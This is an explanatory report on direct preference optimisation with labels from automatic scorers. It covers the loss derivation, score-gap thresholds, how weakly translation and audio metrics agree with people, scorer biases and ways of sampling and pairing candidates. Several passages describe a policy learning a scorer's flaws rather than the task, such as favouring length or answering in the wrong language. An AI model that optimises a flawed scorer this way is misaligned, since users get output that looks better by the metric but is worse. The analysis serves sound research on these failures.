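# Direct preference optimisation from automatic scores: building preference pairs, filtering them by score gap, and the risk of learning the scorer

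## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs, and where the scorer comes in

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model, usually a large language model, on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones and less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

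In the original design, people compare the answers. That is slow and expensive, and for many tasks nobody has collected the comparisons. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, found no preference data for translation from English into Slovene, so they used an automatic translation metric to score the answers. Other developers use a score for how well a sound clip matches its caption, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or a language model with a written rubric. In this report, "scorer" means any automatic procedure that gives an answer a number in place of a human judge.

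Labels now usually come from scorers. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods use a strong language model's ratings of other models' answers. Lambert also interprets the literature as showing that DPO falls slightly short of reinforcement learning in final quality, and attributes DPO's continued wide use to its simplicity.

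A model trained on a scorer's labels should get better at whatever the scorer measures. Whether it also gets better at the task depends in part on the DPO loss, which does not include the size of the score gap between the two responses in a pair.

### Policy, reference model and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy when it belongs to the model being trained. DPO measures changes in the policy relative to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. Write π(y|x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x under the policy, and π₀(y|x) for its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio of an answer is log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), which is zero for every answer when training starts. A log-ratio of +2 means the answer has become about 7.4 times as likely as it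 was before training, and a log-ratio of −3 means it has become about one-twentieth as likely.

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how comparisons come about. DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring answer a to answer b is

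P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

RLHF uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the human comparisons. Then they adjust the policy to maximise

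average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The positive number β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. This second stage usually uses reinforcement learning, which requires sampling from the policy throughout training and keeping several large networks running at once.

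### From the penalised reward to the DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, goes through the algebra line by line; the outline is short. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, over the policy's own answers, of the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with reward. Rescale it so that it sums to one over all answers and it becomes a probability distribution in its own right. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

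π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one has a reward higher by 1. With β = 1 the best policy produces the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

As a recipe the formula is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to run it backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

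r(x, y) = β × (log-ratio of y) + β × log Z(x).

So every policy is the best policy for some reward, and one can read that reward off its log-ratios. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the implicit margin:

m = β × (log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer).

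Under the Bradley–Terry model the policy thus predicts with probability σ(m) that the chosen answer wins. Making the labels in the dataset as probable as possible means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(m).

This is the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, log-ratios can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither preferences nor the best policy. However, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only at their exact optima, which a finite training run on a finite set of pairs does not reach.

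Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, write the bracket in the implicit margin as the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected under the policy, minus the same gap under the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its two log-probabilities once and store them. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, class DPO as offline reinforcement learning because the policy generates nothing during training, so the data are fixed in advance and there is no exploration. DPO removed the separate reward model from RLHF, but using a scorer to build the dataset brings back a separate judge.

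### One pair in numbers

Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the implicit margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training with β = 0.1 then brings the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3, the implicit margin becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The predicted probability that the chosen answer wins rises to 62%, and the loss falls to 0.474.

A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to β × σ(−m). The weight σ(−m) was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.378, so this pair changes the policy less than before. A pair with a margin of −0.5, where the policy has shifted towards the rejected answer, would have a weight of 0.622. Rafailov and colleagues report that the weighting is necessary. A baseline that raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected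 ones without it produced summaries of Reddit posts that mostly repeated the word "when".

The predicted probability reaches 90% when the implicit margin reaches 2.2. This requires the two log-ratios to differ by 22 when β = 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model, because a smaller departure is enough to bring the loss down. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Vajda and colleagues, who settled on 0.1, say that a higher β fits the pairs more closely, which is the reverse of what the derivation shows. The mistake is easy to make because β also multiplies the gradient, which makes the first steps larger.

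The margin would also be 0.5 if the log-ratios were −1 and −6, with both answers less likely than before training. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and Lambert describes it as common for both answers to lose probability, the rejected one faster, while texts that appear in neither column of the dataset gain it. How much harm this does is not well understood.

### The pipeline with a scorer

A scorer-driven DPO run has six steps and an optional seventh.

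1. Collect prompts. They need no model answers, which is much of the attraction.
2. Sample several candidate answers to each prompt, from the policy itself, from other models or from both. Answers sampled from the model in training, in its current state, are on-policy.
3. Run the scorer on every candidate.
4. Join candidates into preference pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one.
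5. Filter the pairs. The score gap is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and a developer may throw away every pair whose gap lies below some threshold, the minimum gap.
6. Train on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss, using the starting model as the reference model.
7. If desired, sample new candidates from the trained policy and go round again. The old ones no longer represent what the policy writes, and Lambert counts such stale data among the likely reasons why DPO trails reinforcement learning.

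*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional method, in which the policy generates five answers per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

DPO has been used with automatic scores since it was introduced. In their first experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2-large, to continue the opening words of film reviews so that the reviews were positive. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used an automatic sentiment classifier to choose the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. At every distance from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher average classifier score than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. This is good evidence that DPO optimises efficiently,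 but it doesn't show how DPO behaves with an imperfect scorer, because the experiment defined success as the classifier's score. The paper leaves open how overoptimisation, in which further training towards the scorer lowers true quality, would appear in DPO.

The Slovene project is closer to ordinary use. Vajda and colleagues had two models, including GaMS-9B-Instruct, the one they meant to improve, translate some 97,000 English encyclopedia and news articles. If only one of the two translations was in Slovene, or only one was complete, the team labelled that one as preferred. They scored the remaining pairs with CometKiwi, a metric that estimates translation quality without a human translation to compare against, and kept only those whose scores differed by more than 0.05. The final set had about 35,000 pairs, 55% of them labelled using CometKiwi. The team created a fifth of the set by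 adding an unwanted heading such as "Slovene translation:" to a good translation and labelling the result as rejected.

On unseen Wikipedia articles, the share of translations in the wrong language or cut short fell from 13% to 0.8%. The average score of the other translations on COMET, the family of metrics that includes CometKiwi, rose from 0.722 to 0.757. The first result is easier to trust because a text in the wrong language is a failure by any standard, whereas we would also expect a higher COMET score from a policy that had only learned which outputs the metric scores highly. On SloBench, a public benchmark with other metrics, the gain was small. Average BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, rose from 0.277 to 0.281. However, SloBench tests single sentences, and the starting model made its gross errors mostly on longer texts.

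### Five translations of one sentence

Suppose that a policy has produced five translations of a single sentence, and that a metric gives them these scores: A 0.86, B 0.85, C 0.82, D 0.78 and E 0.71. Five candidates make ten possible pairs. Compare two of them at the first step of training:

| Pair | Score gap | Label in the dataset | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | A chosen, B rejected | 0.693 | 0.5 |
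| A and E | 0.15 | A chosen, E rejected | 0.693 | 0.5 |

The rows differ only in the score gap, which does not appear in the loss. Plain DPO uses the scores only to put the two answers in order. The implicit margins of the two pairs may still come to differ during training, because B and E are different texts and one may be easier for the policy to separate from A than the other. The scorer fixes the score gap before training, while the implicit margin depends on the policy's own probabilities.

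Using only the order of the scores has some merit. Xiao and Zhu point out that a model fitted to absolute human ratings does worse when raters use the scale inconsistently, and that relative preferences carry over better to new cases. An automatic metric's scale can be just as uneven from one sentence to the next.

Human comparisons carry information about the strength of a preference that a scorer's comparisons lack. If 55 of 100 people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest at an implicit margin of m = 0.2, where σ(m) = 0.55. If 95 prefer A, it is lowest at m = 2.9. Few datasets have 100 people compare the same pair, but disagreement spread over many similar pairs has much the same effect. A metric that returns the same scores every time will always rank A above B, whether the score gap is 0.01 or 0.15, so the loss on that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

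This would do little harm if the metric were always right. But its typical error is a few hundredths, so its ordering of A and B is little better than chance, and training still pushes the policy from B towards A as hard as from E towards A. Wrong orderings caused by random error in the scores are label noise, and Vajda and colleagues introduced their threshold of 0.05 to keep it out. A minimum gap restores the lost information only crudely, since each pair either counts in full or is dropped. A threshold of 0.05 keeps six of the ten pairs, including A and E, and drops A and B, which reduces label noise but leaves fewer pairs to train on.

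### The length-controlled win rate

Many experiments on DPO with language models report their results as a length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the plain win rate. A model identical to the baseline gets 50%.

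Language-model judges are biased towards long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did when prompted simply to pick the better one. The effect is large on AlpacaEval. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model itself had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

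Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is, and the difference in length between the two answers, compressed so that extreme differences count for little more than large ones. They then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. After the correction, the same change of prompt moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in the comparison, the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (bootstrap p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were openly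 available ones that had gone through RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been training for length, knowingly or not.

The correction adjusts only for length. Dubois and colleagues mention that lists and the order of presentation also influence such judges, and Lambert adds that judges favour text resembling their own. AlpacaEval randomises the order, but a bias towards lists or text like the judge's own can still raise a length-controlled win rate.

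## What an automatic score measures, and how far it agrees with people

Developers hope that a scorer's number tracks the quality of an answer. What it actually measures depends on how they built the scorer.

### The kinds of scorer

Learned translation metrics predict the rating a person would give a translation. In COMET, a multilingual language model takes the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation, and an added output layer produces a score, normally between 0 and 1 (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). Its developers trained it on people's ratings of earlier translations. CometKiwi works the same way without the reference. Google's MetricX predicts the amount of error on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better. All three learn to rate one translation at a time, but pair labelling uses them to compare two.

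For sound, the usual scorer is CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining). It has two networks, one that turns a clip into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. Training pulls the vectors of a clip and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched clips and captions apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

CLAPScore = max( (a · t) / (‖a‖ ‖t‖), 0 ),

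where a is the clip's vector and t the caption's. Some developers leave out the cut-off at zero. No human rating enters the standard training, so a high score means that the clip resembles the sounds that came with similar captions in the training data.

A reward model is trained on human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. Its scores have no natural unit or zero point, because training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) uses this approach to build a translation metric.

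A language-model judge needs no special training. Developers write a rubric and ask the model for a grade, but how they get the grade can matter as much as the model. *AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) used an audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to pick which of two clips better matched a caption. The model agreed with listeners on 61.0% of pairs when asked to choose directly. Agreement rose to 77.6% when the researchers instead asked a yes-or-no question about each clip separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

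Some tasks allow a check against a known answer. A script can compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the correct number, or run a program on test cases, then return 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

### Ranking systems is easier than ordering two answers

Researchers usually judge a metric by how well its average scores over a test set rank translation systems. Labelling preference pairs requires the metric to rank two answers to the same prompt correctly, and a metric that ranks systems well can still do this poorly.

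Suppose that system A translates every sentence slightly better than system B, by 0.02 on the metric's scale, and that the metric's error in comparing two translations is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a single sentence, A scores higher only 58% of the time. Over 400 sentences, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.005, and A almost always has the higher average. A developer labelling preference pairs has only one comparison per pair, so the error doesn't average out within a pair.

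In practice, agreement with people is much higher for systems than for individual translations. On data from 2022, Tan and Monz report that CometKiwi ordered 78.8% of system pairs as human raters did, but only 55.5% of pairs of individual translations. WMT is an annual machine translation conference whose organisers collect human ratings of competing systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap for language-model judges. GPT-4.1, with a simple grading prompt, had the highest agreement of all scorers on systems, 0.849. On individual segments (here mostly paragraphs) its agreement was 0.489, lower than that of chrF, a metric from 2015 that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

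The segment figures need careful interpretation because they also count correctly predicted ties. One control in the WMT25 test predicts quality from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It was right 19% of the time, which must be about the share of ties in the human ratings, so random ordering would be right about 40% of the time. Another control uses the translation without the source or the reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is correct. It scored 0.494, slightly above both GPT-4.1 and the 2022 version of CometKiwi (0.484). Much of what these scorers measure in a single paragraph may therefore be fluency.

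Averaging doesn't make every metric reliable either. CometKiwi's system-level agreement with people on the WMT25 data was 0.526, compared with 0.509 for the control that ignores the translation. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder, longer texts and a wider range of languages made the results differ from earlier years, and some of the competing systems had been tuned on metrics of this family.

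### Three metrics on 25,824 translations

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pair labelling in translation. Like a developer building DPO data, the researchers had to use automatic scores to pick the best output, in their case from up to 26 machine translations of each document, with no human reference for most of the languages. To find out which metric to trust, they tested three that need no reference on the previous year's WMT data, where people had already rated translations from 0 to 100 and marked the errors. They scored 25,824 of these translations, from 37 systems and seven language pairs, and counted how often each metric ranked two translations in the same order as the human ratings.

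MetricX-24 agreed with people on 58.3% of the pairs, CometKiwi-XL on 56.6%, and xCOMET-XL, a relative of COMET that also marks errors, on 55.9%. Random guessing would agree on 50%. Kanojia and colleagues conclude that individual selections are unreliable and that only differences accumulated over thousands of documents should be trusted.

Two of the three metrics agree less with human ratings when only good translations are compared. The team took the translation with the highest human rating for each of 1,409 paragraphs and correlated the metrics with the ratings across this set. MetricX reached 0.495, xCOMET 0.166 and CometKiwi 0.071. Correlations shrink when the quality range is narrow, but a competent policy also produces a narrow range when it translates the same sentence five times. Across all the candidates for the new documents, the three metrics correlated closely with one another,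 at between 0.79 and 0.87. The team attributes this to the ease of telling usable translations from broken ones, so agreement between metrics is poor evidence that any of them can rank two decent translations.

Human ratings are noisy, so even a perfect metric would not match them on every pair. Zouhar and colleagues put the rank correlation between raters at about 0.3 for the rating method used at WMT25. Ignoring ties, that means two raters order about 65% of pairs the same way. If both make independent errors at the same rate on every pair, each is right about 77% of the time. A metric that matches one of them on 58% of pairs, the published figure, would then pick the truly better translation in about 65% of pairs. These assumptions are crude, but they suggest that the metrics are somewhat more accurate than the published figure implies, though still weak labellers.

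Other work supports this view of human ratings. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human raters alongside automatic metrics and found that the best metrics often matched or outranked them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports only fair agreement between raters under three procedures, although agreement improved when raters saw two translations side by side. This improvement gives some support to collecting human preferences as comparisons, as the original DPO design does.

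### Sound clips and chat answers

CLAP scores follow listeners' judgements only loosely. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ratings of 2,405 natural and generated clips. About four listeners per clip rated how well the caption matched the sound from 0 to 10, and the researchers excluded listeners who gave high marks to deliberately mismatched examples. The rank correlation was 0.280 for one widely used CLAP model and 0.278 for another.

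They then continued training the first model on only 1,925 rated clips. The new objective moved the similarity score towards the listeners' rating and gave well-matched pairs more weight in the contrastive part of the training. The correlation rose to 0.457, and for generated clips it rose from 0.338 to 0.583. But among clips that listeners had rated above 5, it rose only from 0.162 to 0.280, so the improved model is still poor at picking the best of several good clips.

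These correlations mix clips for different captions. Kuan and colleagues tested whether five versions of CLAP could correctly order two clips for the same caption. When listeners' ratings differed by more than two points, CLAP scored the preferred clip higher in 69.8% to 76.0% of pairs. A second test paired a clip that people had accepted with one they had rejected. CLAP scored the accepted clip higher in 64.6% to 69.0% of pairs for captions with two sound events, and in 56.8% to 61.9% for captions with three. CLAP handles the order of events poorly, such as whether a dog barks before or after the thunder, and it seems to become less useful as captions become more complex.

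Agreement depends on the pairs tested as well as the scorer, so 76% for CLAP and 58% for MetricX don't show that CLAP is the better scorer. The test that produced the 76% left out close pairs, which are the hardest to order, and the WMT25 comparison had no such filter.

For general chat answers, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over popular DPO datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They interpret the remaining pairs as wrongly ordered. However, the existing labels came from other procedures, including ratings by GPT-4, and the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the reward model or the label is wrong. If one answer in each pair really is better, every disagreement is a mistake by one of the two, so their error rates must average at least 10% to 15%.

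### Label noise and scorer bias

An agreement figure measures how often a metric is wrong but not whether its mistakes have anything in common, which matters a great deal for training. Label noise consists of mistakes that, across many pairs, favour no particular kind of answer, so even a deterministic metric can produce it. If 40% of the labels are wrong in this way, the other 60% outweigh them, and with enough pairs the policy still moves towards better answers, only more slowly.

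Choices between close candidates can be unstable, as two of the selection methods used by Kanojia and colleagues show. The first combined the rankings of MetricX and CometKiwi, and the second used COMET to reorder the first method's top three candidates. The two methods chose the same translation for only 46% of documents, while picking at random from the three would give about 33%.

A scorer is biased when its mistakes share a direction, and more data only repeats them. The same team found that a language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 translations selected by their first method as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 documents were in the wrong language. A metric that uses no reference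 translation has no input specifying the target language, so it can give a high score to a fluent Russian translation that conveys the meaning well. A policy trained on pairs labelled in this way would learn to answer in Russian. Subtracting a penalty for output in the wrong language, scaled by the identifier's confidence, reduced the number of such outputs to zero and barely worsened the MetricX score. The Slovene project described earlier avoided the problem by checking the language before using CometKiwi.

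A reference translation only partly removes this bias. When Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET Ukrainian translations in place of Russian ones, the average score fell from 0.853 to 0.797. Fluent Russian sentences with an unrelated meaning scored 0.463.

Language-model judges have biases of their own, and developers need different remedies for each:

- Position. A judge that reads two answers in one prompt may favour the one in a particular place. Random ordering turns this bias into label noise, because the favoured place goes to each answer equally often. Grading each answer in a separate prompt avoids it altogether.
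- Length. Judges favour long answers, as the AlpacaEval results described earlier showed. Shuffling cannot help, since the length belongs to the answer itself. People may not be immune: *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* suggests that longer segments may sway raters when a comparison demands a lot of them.
- Self-preference. Judges rate their own output above equally good output from other models. If the candidates come from several models and the judge is one of them, the labels will lean towards its answers. With candidates from a single policy the judge may still favour those that resemble its own writing.

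Metrics that use a reference can be similarly biased towards whoever wrote the reference. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the reference translations that Kanojia's team assembled. It had the highest chrF score of any system against those references, but came eighth in the human evaluation.

### Why a gap of 0.05 means nothing by itself

Vajda and colleagues discarded pairs whose CometKiwi scores differed by 0.05 or less. With another scorer, the same threshold could keep nearly all pairs or almost none. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues estimated how large the gap between two translation systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters also find a statistically significant difference.

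| Scorer | Difference needed between system averages | A gap of 0.05 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22 | 0.017 | about three times as large |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.048 | about the same |
| MetricX-25 | 2.9 | about one-sixtieth |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 3.0 | one-sixtieth |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | less than one-hundredth |

These thresholds apply to averages over a test set. A gap of the same size between two single translations is much weaker evidence because errors don't average out, so being close to CometKiwi's 0.048 doesn't justify the Slovene team's choice of 0.05. BLEU scores are also easy to misread because some authors report them from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. The Slovene model's rise from 0.277 to 0.281 is 0.4 points on the 0-to-100 scale, far below 3.0.

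Even a single metric's scale can change with the software version, the numerical precision and the language. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same translations with two versions of the COMET software. The newer version lowered the English-to-Chinese average from 0.911 to 0.862 and raised the English-to-German average from 0.796 to 0.837. Running the model at reduced precision, with 8-bit integers, raised the Chinese average from 0.842 to 0.881, while the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.290 to 0.031. The relation between scores and human ratings also differs between languages. In the WMT25 data, the best Czech-to-German translations had an average human rating of 98.7 and a CometKiwi score of 0.550. The best English-to-Estonian translations had a lower human rating, 88.9, but a higher CometKiwi score, 0.697. Applying one minimum score gap to a multilingual dataset may therefore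 set a different standard for each language.

Reward models drift further, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't limit their outputs to a range. When Tan and Monz trained theirs with that loss alone, the rewards grew to an average of 17.2 with a standard deviation of 5.4. After they added a penalty for rewards outside the range from −3 to 3, the average was 1.3 and the standard deviation 0.5. A reward gap of 1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation without the penalty and two standard deviations with it.

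They also convert the raw reward r to a score between 0 and 1 with σ(r/τ), choosing the constant τ to spread the scores as evenly as possible. For example, with τ = 1, two translations with raw rewards of 4.09 and 5.00 score 0.984 and 0.993, a gap of about 0.01. With τ = 1.8, the value chosen for a set of strong German translations, they score 0.907 and 0.941, a gap of about 0.035. The order is the same, so plain DPO would receive the same label, but a minimum gap of 0.02 would discard the pair at τ = 1 and keep it at τ = 1.8.

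Human ratings also need a threshold for when two scores really differ. Tan and Monz had to set one when they built pairs from human ratings to train their metric. On the 100-point scale of crowdsourced ratings, they treated translations less than 25 points apart as equally good. On a 25-point scale derived from errors that professional translators had marked, they used a threshold of 0.1, or 0.4% of the scale. The thresholds differ because the professional scale can make finer distinctions. A single punctuation error can separate two translations on that scale, while crowdsourced ratings can vary by many points without a real difference in quality.

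A developer can make gaps comparable across scorers by dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, much as Kanojia and colleagues standardised scores within each document's pool of candidates. However, when all the candidates are nearly identical, the division magnifies trivial differences. Only a comparison with human judgements can show how likely a given gap is to reflect a real difference.

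### Scores with only two values

An exact-answer check counts as a scorer because it gives every answer a number, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Two answers with the same score can't form a pair, so every pair has a gap of 1, and any minimum gap between 0 and 1 keeps the same pairs. The number of pairs depends instead on how often the policy succeeds. If it solves a problem half the time, five attempts have a 94% chance of including both a correct and a wrong answer. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 41%. A judge that grades in whole numbers from 1 to 5 allows more variation than an exact-answer check, but it still produces many ties and has only four possible nonzero gaps.

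Such a check has little label noise but can still be biased, because it is exact only about what it tests. It fails a correct solution in an unexpected format and passes a lucky guess. For structured documents, Kanojia's team checked whether a translation had the same number of HTML paragraphs or JSON elements as the source. This check passed 62.6% of candidates, but it did not test whether the right text was in the right element.

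The team applied this check first, then used a graded metric to rank the translations that passed. The Slovene project used its checks for language and completeness in a similar way. Pairs labelled by a pass-or-fail check have no meaningful score gap, so a minimum gap can filter only pairs labelled by a graded metric.

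## How candidate answers are sampled and joined into pairs

A policy learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. The scorer ranks the two answers in each pair, but how they differ depends on where the candidates came from and how they were paired.

### Where the candidates come from

Most developers sample the candidates from the policy itself. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), about a family of Japanese models, describes a typical procedure. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and another language model graded them from 1 to 10. Because answers from one policy share its vocabulary, format and habits, a pair mostly contrasts things that vary between attempts, such as a mistranslated term or an overlooked instruction. The rejected answers also contain mistakes that the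 policy makes. But if the policy gets something wrong on every attempt, no chosen answer gets it right.

Sampling from several models produces larger and more varied differences between answers, but some of these differences reflect which model wrote the answer. For *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) built MT-Pref, a dataset of 18,000 translation pairs. They collected translations of each sentence from up to six systems and used a metric of the COMET family to pick the best and worst. One older system, NLLB-54B, supplied about 46% of the rejected translations. A policy can lower its loss on such pairs partly by avoiding features typical of NLLB's output, including harmless ones.

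The same thing can happen in the chosen column when a developer adds a much stronger model's answer to the pool. Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative relative of DPO, does this with GPT-4, and so does ALMA-R-Pref, an earlier translation dataset. In ALMA-R-Pref, GPT-4 wrote 45% of the chosen translations, and chosen translations were longer on average than rejected ones. Agrawal and colleagues trained the same translation model on each dataset, with a variant of DPO that has no reference model, and measured its translations out of English:

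| Training data | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.32 | 52.25 |
| MT-Pref | 85.05 | 52.95 |
| ALMA-R-Pref | 84.89 | 49.87 |

After training on ALMA-R-Pref, the model wrote much longer translations. COMET rose, while chrF, the character-matching metric, fell by more than two points. The fall probably came from the candidate pool, in which one source's translations were preferred too often. The labelling metric doesn't explain it, because relabelling MT-Pref with the metrics behind ALMA-R-Pref still gave a chrF of 52.87.

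*More is Less* (2025) reports a similar problem in safety training. When the chosen answers came from an existing dataset and the rejected ones from the policy, the trained model remained vulnerable to attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. Making the chosen and rejected answers equally long did not fix this, so length was not the only sign of which source an answer came from. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), the student model first learns to imitate a teacher model's answers, then starts DPO with verified teacher answers as the chosen ones. This should narrow the stylistic difference between chosen and rejected answers before DPO begins.

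A developer can also produce worse answers by altering the prompt. To get a rejected clip for "a dog barks, then thunder", one can ask the model for thunder followed by a dog. The developers of Tango 2, a text-to-audio model, altered captions in this way. The rejected clip sounds as good as the chosen one but has the events in the wrong order, which CLAP often misses. The label is also more reliable than a CLAP score, since the developer knows what is wrong with the rejected clip. However, such pairs cover only the faults that someone thought of, and the policy may rarely produce them. The unwanted headings in the Slovene project served the same purpose, but the team altered the answer instead of the prompt.

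The best source of candidates may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that a model benefits from different candidates at different stages.

### Pairing rules

The five translations from the earlier example had scores of A 0.86, B 0.85, C 0.82, D 0.78 and E 0.71. Three common rules pair them as follows.

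| Rule | Pairs | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A and E | 0.15 |
| Best against random | A and one of B, C, D or E | 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.15 (average 0.07) |
| All pairs | All ten combinations | 0.01 to 0.15 (average 0.074) |

The standard rule pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst. This gives one pair per prompt and leaves the middle answers, B, C and D, unused. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which five samples per prompt were enough for a large improvement.

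Taking all pairs uses every candidate, but much of the training signal cancels out. With five candidates ranked from A (best) to E (worst), A is chosen in four pairs, B is chosen in three and rejected in one, and C is chosen in two and rejected in two. Every pair has the same weight at the first step, so the direct pushes on C add up to zero. A gets a net push of +4, B +2, D −2 and E −4, so the first step still follows the full ranking. The ten pairs are not independent evidence, though. If the metric has overrated A, the error affects four of them.

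Pairing the best answer with a random one still makes the best answer the chosen one, but the score gap is usually smaller than when it is paired with the worst. In a comparison by Khaki and colleagues (2024), the two methods performed about equally well on several tasks, so the rejected answer may not need to be especially bad.

Scorers with few possible values can give several answers the same score, so pairing needs extra rules. When answers tie in the LLM-jp-4 procedure, the developers pick one of the top-scoring answers at random and pair it with up to two of the lowest-scoring ones. They then discard any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias.

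When answers are only marked right or wrong, each pair joins a correct answer with a wrong one, since no answer can be singled out as best or worst. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge from two screenshots whether an action on a computer had the intended effect. The developers sampled five responses per case, kept up to two with the wrong verdict and paired each with a correct one. From 880 cases they got 559 pairs. At least 321 cases, or 36%, therefore yielded no pairs, and the number is higher if any case yielded two.

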